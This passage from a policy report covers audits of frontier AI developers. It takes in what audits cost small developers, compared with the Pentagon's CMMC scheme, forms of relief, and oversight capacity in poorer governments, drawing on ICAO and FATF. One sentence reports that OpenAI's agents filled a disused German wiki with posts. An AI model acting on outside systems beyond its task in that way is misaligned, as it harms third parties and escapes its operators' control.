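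An AI auditor could make the same omissions. It could accept a developer's definition of "authorised staff", or decline to judge a system under investigation, and still publish hundreds of pages. The regulator could prevent some of this by requiring auditors to write their own interpretation of each requirement and by treating "no conclusion" as a failed check. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker listing each company's stated policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions. An oversight body would update the tracker after material changes. Readers could then see when an earlier conclusion no longer applied.

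Even a carefully worded result can mislead if the developer quotes only part of it. Suppose an auditor writes that it found no unauthorised route from the listed systems between 1 March and 30 April, that one team spent four weeks trying to remove a dummy file, and that nobody examined the overseas data centre. The developer will want to quote only the first part in its advertising, so the law should require it to quote the rest as well.

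## Helping smaller developers meet the requirements

Current American law largely exempts small developers, because Illinois requires audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million. Small developers would be affected if legislators lowered that threshold or based the audit requirement on a model's capabilities alone.

### Who may struggle

A company that crosses a threshold must meet all the requirements at once. If its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it may have to produce a year of access logs and approval forms that it did not keep.

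Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, have a different difficulty, because they may need an expensive audit of a product they give away. The rule that two managers must approve every copy of the weights is pointless once the weights are public, but it still matters before release, when a thief could take an unfinished version that nobody has tested. The tests also need to be stricter than for other models, because the developer can't recall a published model or watch how people use it.

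Audit requirements may unintentionally cover universities and public laboratories. If a law counts the original training run towards the compute threshold, as the Illinois wording may, a university could cross the threshold by fine-tuning another developer's large model. A revenue test might not exempt it, since a large private university can take in more than $500 million a year from students, grants and hospitals even if the laboratory doing the work has only six staff.

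### Why the cost falls unevenly

Much of an audit costs the same whatever the company's size, because the auditor always has to learn how the systems work, find every route to the weights and write a report. If that fixed cost is $2 million, it would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $10 million.

Measuring the cost of an audit against revenue can exaggerate the problem, however. At the rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, and a $2 million audit adds only 1.4%. A start-up that can raise the money for such a run can also pay an auditor, even if it has no customers yet.

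The burden is heavier for a developer at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, because the same audit would add about 14% to the cost of a $14 million training run. The burden is heaviest for a university that trains on donated computers or fine-tunes a downloaded model, because it may have no large training budget.

### The Pentagon's scheme for defence contractors

The American defence industry has already had a dispute over outside security audits of small companies. A machine shop with a dozen employees may hold drawings that a foreign government would like to steal. Since 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors with sensitive information to follow security rules written by NIST, but it mostly let them report their own compliance. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means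 for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors were following the rules. It has three levels. The requirement counts in the table come from the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO).

| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Planned check | Check during the 2026 pause |
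|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with non-public contract information | 15 | Yearly self-assessment | The same |
| 2 | Contractors with sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | For many, an outside assessment every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Contractors on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Extra controls on top of Level 2 | Government assessment | Suspended |

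The Pentagon estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that an outside Level 2 assessment costs $101,752 for a small company and $112,345 for a larger one. That is about 2% of revenue for a contractor that brings in $5 million and about 0.02% for one that brings in $500 million.

The assessor charges the small company less than the larger one ($31,234 against $52,056), but the small company spends more on taking part in the assessment ($45,509 against $28,600). The estimates assume that the small company has to hire outside computer specialists at $260 an hour, while the larger company uses its own staff at $54 to $97 an hour. A small AI developer might have good engineers but nobody who has prepared for an audit before, so it too would have to pay for outside help.

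These figures leave out the cost of the security itself, because contractors should have had it in place since 2017. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that the total, including security, could reach $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The agency was campaigning against the scheme, so its estimates may be high. Even so, by these estimates, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessment.

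At Level 3 the difference is much larger. The Federal Register estimates that the extra security controls would cost a small company $2.7 million, plus $490,000 a year. The $2.7 million alone is about 24 times the cost of the Level 2 and Level 3 assessments combined. Protecting a frontier model against foreign intelligence services would probably also cost far more than the audit, so a government that paid only the auditor's fee would leave a small developer to pay most of the cost.

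### Too few assessors, then a pause

CSIS reports that by late 2025 the scheme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The official estimates assume that three assessors spend a combined 120 hours on a small company, or one week each. If all 633 worked only on these assessments for 48 weeks a year, they could assess about 10,000 companies annually. A contractor's chief executive told ExecutiveGov that about 100,000 companies needed Level 2 certification and roughly 1% had it. At that pace the first round would take about ten years, although each certificate lasts only three years.

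On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments, which was due to take effect on 10 November. Contractors must still follow the security rules and assess themselves, and the government does some spot checks. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that costs and the shortage of assessors were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*.

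The Pentagon then asked companies for their views. More than half of those that replied supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Some objected to the assessors' fees, but many of the complaints were about the cost of being secure. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the press coverage by the security company Hive Systems, lists software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information needs protection.

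The pause also brought back the weakness that had led to the scheme. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes how two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate security assessments and missing controls. The alleged failures ran from 2018 to 2024. A penalty imposed years later may deter other companies, but it can't reverse a theft that has already happened.

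Suspending a legal duty doesn't always relieve small companies, because their customers may still insist on it. In a survey by Redspin, only 10.6% of subcontractors said the larger companies they supply had paused their own requirements. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of all respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so it has an interest in that result, and companies that had given up on defence work were probably less likely to answer.

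By late October a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems says the options include restarting outside assessments in a narrower form, but the Pentagon had not approved any of them. The requirement was still suspended when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

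### Forms of relief

| Relief | What the developer saves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The whole cost of the audit | No outsider checks how it protects a capable model |
| Lighter duties | The most expensive checks | The danger lies in the part left out |
| Longer deadlines | Money in the first year | The weights stay exposed in the meantime |
| Acceptance of earlier audits | Repeated work | The earlier auditor never looked at the systems that hold the weights |
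| Templates | Consultants' and lawyers' time | The developer copies procedures it doesn't follow |
| Shared secure computing | Much of the cost of security | One break-in exposes several developers |
| Subsidised assessments | The auditor's fee | The developer can't afford the repairs |
| Pre-audit advice | A failed first audit and wasted purchases | The adviser teaches it to pass without becoming safer |

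Lighter duties for smaller developers would not necessarily weaken protection of the model weights. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate tests of a model's behaviour as the most expensive kind of audit, because they require scarce specialists and must be repeated often. They rate checks on access controls, logs and monitoring as cheaper, since ordinary computer-security auditors can do much of the work. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and are not based on measured costs. A regulator could require the cheaper checks every year and the full set of model tests only when a developer trains a substantially more capable model.

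A narrower scope can save money without lowering the standard. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told Congress that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a CMMC Level 2 assessment, make any repairs and pay the assessor. Contractors complained that unclear markings force them to protect whole packages of data because a few pages are sensitive, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Lattie wanted the Pentagon to "aim the bar at the information that matters". An AI developer could keep its weights on a small, isolated group of servers, and the auditor would then need to check its other systems only for stray copies of the weights and routes into those servers.

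Deadlines work best when they are short and apply to specific faults. Under CMMC, a Level 2 contractor with certain gaps can receive a conditional status but must close the gaps within 180 days. An AI developer could have a similar period to replace an old logging system, if it had already blocked any way to steal the weights.

According to Mondaq, California's SB 813 directs the state to let companies reuse earlier audit reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of what those reports leave out. For example, a developer might already have a SOC 2 report on its office network. The new auditor could rely on that report's account of how the company removes former employees' passwords, but would still have to check the training servers if the report didn't cover them.

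Templates are the cheapest help to provide. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association, offers free CMMC checklists, guides and videos to members and non-members, according to Contractor. A template for recording approvals would save an AI developer a few days of work, but it wouldn't ensure that managers read the requests. The universities' technology association wants more access to the Pentagon's own compliance experts and more flexible requirements, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026).

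Shared computing could save much more because it spreads the cost of security. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems. For AI, a public body might run a protected cluster where ten small developers could train models and store weights. If securing it cost $20 million, each would pay $2 million. An auditor could examine the cluster once, then check each developer's accounts and approvals separately.

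Such a cluster would attract thieves, and its operator might be able to see ten companies' research. The cluster also wouldn't protect copies kept elsewhere. A manufacturer at the hearing pointed out that machinists would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor, and AI researchers will similarly want to move some files to other machines.

Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant or cost-sharing programmes that cover CMMC compliance. CSIS also suggests ten-year federal loans, which the government could forgive if a contractor met performance targets. Loans would help because a company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for security and an assessment before it earns anything. A small AI developer would be in the same position if it had to pass an audit before releasing its first model.

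### What European law offers

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to give small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Member states must also provide training and channels for advice, and fees for compulsory product assessments must take a firm's size into account. Most of these measures are more useful to companies that build AI products, such as hiring software, than to small developers of frontier models.

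Developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Small and mid-sized signatories to the Code of Practice can comply with it in simpler ways and ask the Commission's AI Office for support.

A developer's need for help is hard to measure. Under the usual European definition, a small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A start-up with 100 researchers, no sales and €1 billion from investors could therefore qualify for help it doesn't need.

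### Should small developers be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption argue that uniform requirements protect the largest companies from competition. A contractor that already has a compliant network can bid for its next contract at little extra cost, while a newcomer has to build one first. CSIS calls this an asymmetric advantage for incumbents. In AI, a handful of companies already have most of the customers and computing power. If compliance kept new developers out of the market, buyers would have less choice, and a security flaw at one large company would affect more of them.

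Opponents reply that a stolen model is equally dangerous whether its developer had 20 employees or 20,000, and that the smaller company may be easier to steal from. CSIS makes the same point about weapons data.

Most small developers train models far below the frontier, so exempting them from audits would usually do little harm. An exemption becomes risky when a small company trains a highly capable model, and better algorithms are making that cheaper to do. An exemption based on revenue would cover such a company until its sales reached the threshold, and the model's weights could have been stolen a year before then.

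There is little evidence on how much audits reduce competition. The Small Business Administration said the burden had led many companies to leave defence work or consider leaving, but its announcement gave no number. Defence suppliers also differ from AI developers, since few machine shops can raise $100 million from investors. The argument that audits reduce competition is therefore stronger for universities and companies that adapt existing models than for a start-up that trains its own frontier model.

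A regulator could exempt developers whose models are clearly below a set level of capability and help the rest pay for their audits. A public testing centre could run a short, free test to decide which developers are exempt. The test would sometimes be wrong, so a borderline model should be treated as above the level until a fuller test shows otherwise.

Subsidies would be affordable. If 20 small developers each needed a $2 million audit, the total would be $40 million a year. A levy of 0.04% on large developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would cover it.

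### Why the adviser should not be the auditor

A developer with 15 employees and only one department cannot meet a rule that two people from different departments must approve every copy of the weights. An adviser might suggest that the firm hosting its servers give the second approval. If the host then approved every request automatically, and the same adviser later carried out the audit, the adviser would have an obvious reason to overlook that flaw.

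Selling both services also gives an auditor a reason to be too strict. It could fail a company over a trivial fault and then offer to fix it for a fee. A small developer with no security specialists would struggle to tell whether the work was necessary.

Hiring one firm to advise and another to audit presumably costs more than hiring one for both, because each firm has to learn how the company operates. A consultant told ExecutiveGov that many small defence contractors pay $50,000 to $100,000 for an assessment and the advice beforehand. The adviser can reduce the extra cost by leaving the auditor a list of systems, a diagram of how the weights move and the reason for each control. The auditor can start from these and check them against the systems themselves.

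Keeping audits separate from advice shouldn't stop an auditor from explaining what a requirement means or why a piece of evidence failed. But the auditor shouldn't design the fix, recommend an adviser that pays it for referrals, or tell the developer which records it will sample. If a public body funds both services, different organisations should provide them. The adviser's future funding shouldn't depend on how many of its clients pass, because it would then earn most by coaching them for the test.

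### What the support should depend on

A developer that accepts help should first set up a few basic protections, such as blocking public access to the weights and keeping a log that its administrators can't edit. These cost little compared with an isolated network. A developer that can't set up even these should keep its model on a shared secure cluster or delay training until it can.

A regulator could pay a grant in stages. It might release 40% when the developer and its adviser agree on a plan, 40% when the new controls are running, and 20% after the auditor has re-tested them. The last payment should depend on the developer giving the auditor full access and fixing the faults the audit finds. It shouldn't require a clean first audit, because that would give the developer a reason to hide faults.

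A grant for testing should require open-weight developers to finish the tests before they publish the weights, because later fixes would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. These tests should include attempts to retrain the model for harm.

Help should also end once a developer can pay for its own audits, such as after it raises $1 billion or joins a larger company. The regulator could then ask it to repay recent grants. Counting the revenue and funding of affiliates when deciding who qualifies would stop a large company from setting up a 20-person subsidiary to train its most dangerous model at public expense.

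## Helping governments with few resources

Governments need skilled staff they can keep for years, while small developers need help to get through an audit. An international scheme like ICAO's audits the government itself. Under a national scheme, the government has to supervise the auditors and understand their reports.

Suppose a ministry with two AI specialists receives a 200-page report on a data centre that holds a frontier model's weights. The auditor found two approvals for each of 312 copies of the weights. Someone at the ministry has to notice that the auditor examined only one of the two server halls and ask why, but probably nobody will if both specialists have left for better-paid jobs.

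Many governments still struggle to staff and fund the oversight of aviation, which they have regulated for generations. According to ICAO, more than half of states had difficulty ensuring that they had enough staff to oversee safety in 2022–2024. More than 45% didn't show that their authorities could recruit and keep qualified technical people, and almost 35% had no effective way to fund each authority properly.

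### From emergency help to five-year projects

After a security audit, ICAO offers help that depends on the faults found. Its security support section may give immediate help to a state with serious faults, while its capacity development bureau runs longer projects. The section and the state agree on an improvement plan, which can include tasks for other governments and regional organisations. ICAO's security officers in seven regional offices, from Lima to Bangkok, are the first contact for states that need help.

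The longer projects can run years past their planned end. ICAO's *Capacity Development and Implementation Project Summaries* describes one in Angola that began in October 2022 and was meant to take less than a year, but ICAO has extended it to December 2027. The work includes preparing two airports for certification.

States can also buy a standard package from ICAO for a particular task. The package for preparing for a safety audit costs $19,600. An expert works remotely with the state's officials for 15 days spread over three months, and 12 people take a 40-hour computer-based course. They learn to assess their own country, collect evidence and write a realistic corrective action plan. ICAO accepts no responsibility for the result of the audit. According to an ICAO overview, it has delivered more than 200 packages of various kinds since 2020, benefiting 109 states.

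ICAO therefore sells preparation for audits that it also conducts. Different bureaus do the two jobs, which reduces the conflict of interest, but an AI scheme could avoid the conflict by using separate organisations.

Some states need help before an audit is worth doing. In its second round of security audits, from 2008 to 2013, ICAO referred certain states to its support section first, because earlier audits, follow-up visits or paperwork had shown that they would benefit. This avoids paying for an audit that would mostly confirm known faults, but other governments get no new audit result in the meantime. Referral would suit a country that has yet to set up an AI regulator, but not one where a developer may have left model weights exposed.

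ICAO has a general policy of helping states apply its standards, called No Country Left Behind, which is one of six strategic goals in its plan for 2026 to 2050. The 2025 Assembly brought 25 new agreements to support particular regions and countries, according to an ICAO announcement.

### Who pays and who benefits

ICAO's capacity development programme spent $297.4 million from 2022 to 2024 and helped more than 112 states, according to *Programa de Desarrollo de Capacidad e Implementación de la OACI* (2025). Governments funding their own projects provided 98% of the money.

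Donors gave the other $5.8 million, of which $4.4 million came from the United Nations Environment Programme. The remaining $1.4 million is about $12,500 for each of the 112 states over three years, less than the price of one audit preparation package. ICAO also has voluntary funds for particular subjects. The one for aviation security and border procedures received 3.1 million Canadian dollars in 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly*.

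| Region | Programme spending, 2022–2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | $235.2 million | 79.1% |
| Africa | $28.9 million | 9.7% |
| Middle East | $24.0 million | 8.1% |
| Asia and the Pacific | $6.6 million | 2.2% |
| Europe | $2.7 million | 0.9% |

Spending depends on what governments request and can pay for, so the table is a poor guide to need. The total also overstates the help with oversight, because equipment and subcontracts took 68% of the money and training took 1.3%. A government that buys navigation equipment through ICAO adds to the total but gains no inspectors. Security and border procedures together received less than 3% of the money.

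Help with nuclear security is also uneven. The IAEA sends security missions only on request, and its first 100 went mostly to Europe and seldom to Africa. Part of the gap may reflect how much nuclear material each region has to protect. But a scheme that offers help only on request will tend to miss governments that have nobody to write the request.

### Whether the help works

According to ICAO, follow-up visits after the first round of security audits found that improvement varied between regions and often between neighbouring states. These visits show what happened after the audits, but not how much the assistance contributed to it.

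The record on urgent faults is less encouraging, even though the security support section exists mainly to help states resolve the serious deficiencies that audits find (ICAO's *Implementation Support and Development Section*). In 2025 ICAO identified eight new significant security concerns and states resolved three, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. If nothing else changed, the number of unresolved concerns rose from 24 to 29 that year.

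This doesn't prove that the help failed. ICAO tries to audit the riskiest states first, so it should expect to find serious faults, and more might have stayed unresolved without the help.

Comparing states that received help with states that didn't could mislead in either direction. A government that pays for a package probably wants to improve anyway, which would make the package look more effective than it is. Assistance could also look less effective than it is, because the states that ICAO refers to it before an audit are likely to be among the weakest. A fairer test would be to choose states at random from a waiting list, help them first, and compare their next audit results with those of the other states on the list.

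ICAO has been trying to measure the effect of its security assistance for at least a decade. Its *Report on the Implementation Support and Development* (2016) describes work on indicators of effectiveness, and its website still describes a search for partners to supply the data. Clients report high satisfaction with the capacity bureau's services, but a ministry may be satisfied even if some bags at its airports go unscreened. Anyone who sets up a similar programme for AI should decide what to measure before making the first grant.

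### Five states with one inspectorate

Grenada, Saint Lucia and three neighbouring island states have delegated aviation safety oversight to a shared body, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. ICAO visited this authority, instead of five small national offices, in 2022 and 2023 to check whether it had corrected earlier faults.

Pooling could save even more in AI, where specialists are scarcer. Suppose a competent inspectorate needs eight people, covering computer security, model testing and law, at $150,000 a year each. A country acting alone would pay $1.2 million for a team that might have little to inspect. Five countries sharing the team would pay $240,000 each, and the team would get enough practice to keep its skills.

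The five governments would still have to agree on whose case came first, and each would need a law that let the shared inspectors enter buildings and demand records. A regional body can't fine a company unless its members give it that power. If one member hosted the region's only large data centre, the others might suspect that its government was influencing the inspectors.

### What a public list does to a poor country

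The Financial Action Task Force relies more on pressure. When it puts a country on one of its public lists, foreign banks may grow wary, and exporters who have broken no law can then face delays and extra costs because a government ministry fell short.

This burden can be worse for a poor country. A rich government can quickly hire investigators and lawyers to get off the list, while a poor one may have to find the same staff as the listing reduces its trade and tax revenue. Compliance with the task force's recommendations rose sharply between 2012 and 2022, which suggests that pressure can change laws. But prosecutors and inspectors cost more than laws, and pressure doesn't provide the money to pay them.

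A list of countries with weak AI oversight could do similar damage if cloud companies or chip suppliers reacted by pulling out of those countries. Whoever kept the list should therefore separate governments that refuse to act from those that lack the means. A country could stay off the list while it carried out an agreed plan with outside help, as long as it had dealt with any immediate danger.

### What AI rules require outside the leading countries

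*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. It found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it, across 16 of the 20 jurisdictions.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act, although the paper's abstract mentions only the EU provision. Ninety provisions mention self-assessment, and 30 allow for an independent third party. Most provisions name a type of test without specifying what counts as failing it, so an auditor would have no requirement to check against.

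Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more technical staff than most governments could hire, yet it tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't order changes to them.

Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Both countries would need officials who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, in a field with few specialists anywhere. In South Africa, which withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026, Schwab and colleagues found none of the rules they were looking for.

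The researchers studied what the rules require, but not whether anyone has the staff or money to apply them. Their sample includes wealthy places such as Switzerland but none of the world's poorest countries, so it probably makes worldwide capacity look greater than it is.

### Borrowing what a government can't build

National AI safety institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that such institutes have both technical staff and the standing of a government body. It adds that they don't depend on selling standards, whereas ISO and IEC keep most of theirs behind a paywall. The institutes can share test methods and train officials from other countries. A ministry can use a shared test on any model it can reach over the internet, but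 the network can't give it a developer's access logs or the power to demand them.

Staff exchanges would transfer skills that are hard to learn from a manual. In 2024, 81 people from 23 countries were working at ICAO on loan, 68 of them free of charge. From 2022 to 2024, 31 states lent auditors to its safety programme for short periods. These states included Chad, Mauritania and Togo as well as Britain and the United States, so auditors from poorer countries also gained experience abroad. In the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a group of European governments, experts from member states train other members' security auditors and inspectors (ECAC's *Capacity building programme for security matters*).

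An AI institute could take an official from Nairobi onto a testing team for a year, or lend one of its own staff to the Kenyan regulator. The main risk is that a developer hires the official as soon as the training ends. Requiring the official to return home for two years would help, if the job there paid enough to be worth keeping.

Governments can also accept each other's checks. In aviation, "one stop security" lets connecting passengers skip a second screening if the transit country has recognised the security measures at their departure airport. International Airport Review explains that the arrangement also involves verifying and monitoring those measures.

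A small country could similarly accept another regulator's audit of OpenAI instead of ordering its own. At first, this recognition would go only one way, because the small country would have no audits to offer in return. The country would also need to see more than the public summary. An Illinois developer can redact its report even for state officials, so a foreign ministry could hardly judge how thorough the audit had been. A regional inspectorate could use secure equipment to read the full report and then advise all its members.

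The earlier audit may also have missed what matters locally. Tests in English don't show whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili, and an inspection in California doesn't cover weights stored in a Kenyan data centre. The second government would have to check those points itself, but that would be much less work than a complete audit.

### Who would pay, and who would learn the secrets

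Help that depends on donors can stop when their priorities change. A European Union project helped aviation security authorities in Africa, the Middle East and Asia for almost six years, partly by training national auditors, and ended on 30 November 2025 (ECAC's *Closure of the CASE II Project*). ICAO says the audits themselves have become more dependent on voluntary funding and borrowed staff, and only Britain provided a long-term expert for the security programme from 2022 to 2024.

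A levy on large AI developers would provide steadier funding than donations. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million a year, several times what donors gave ICAO's capacity programme. The developers shouldn't choose which governments receive the money, because they could then reward lenient regulators. Their home countries would have to agree to the levy, and might if poorly guarded model weights abroad threatened them too.

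Support may also spread dangerous knowledge. An official who learns how to inspect a secure network learns something about breaking into one, and some governments would like to steal a frontier model. Trainers can leave out much of the dangerous material. Officials can practise on an invented company with harmless files and study the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND has already published, without seeing a real developer's network plans or the questions in a biological weapons test.

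However, if the details of a test are kept secret and a government receives only the result, it has to trust whoever ran the test. Two people from a regional inspectorate could examine the details under strict controls, which would give several governments some independent assurance without sending the material to each of them.

### Is there anything to inspect?

Many countries have no frontier developer and no suitable data centre. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the sites where cloud companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of these had sites offering AI chips. A government with few doctors or teachers could reasonably refuse to pay for experts on protecting model weights.

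AI models developed elsewhere can still harm the citizens of a government with few resources. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's training decisions largely determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but people can make the images wherever the model is available. People can also run smaller open-weight models on ordinary computers, without a cloud company monitoring their use. AI agents have already interfered with systems far from their developers, as when OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with posts.

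These risks justify a different kind of capacity than hosting a developer does. Two or three people could read foreign audits, report incidents and advise ministries on what to buy. Japan uses its purchasing power through a 2026 guideline that requires checks before the government uses a generative AI system and again after a major model update, but the guideline binds only companies that sell to the state. A small market has less influence over a large developer, so several governments might have to buy together. If a company later plans a data centre for frontier models in the country, the government should arrange for security inspectors before the centre opens.

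### Standards written by a few rich countries

Poorer governments may end up applying rules they had no part in writing. Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income, according to Schwab and colleagues. A standard written by the countries with the largest AI industries could suit their companies and require paperwork that a new regulator can't process.

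A small group does have advantages. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three possible groups, by judgement rather than measurement, on how quickly they could respond, how much expertise they would have and how widely others would accept their work. It rates a group of 11 mostly wealthy signatories of a 2024 declaration on AI safety high on speed and expertise but low on acceptance. It rates a globally inclusive group low on speed and expertise but high on acceptance, and places one built around the United States and China in between on speed and acceptance.

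The paper proposes using all three, for different standards. For audits, a small expert group could revise the technical tests every few months. A wider group could decide what other governments may see, how long a poor country has to comply and when a country goes on a public list. Those questions depend less on technical knowledge, and poorer countries have the most to lose from the answers.

A seat in the wider group does little for a government that has nobody to send who understands the draft. Neighbouring countries could share a delegate, paid from the same fund as their inspectors. Kenya and Nigeria would have plenty to contribute, since their bills contain some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found.
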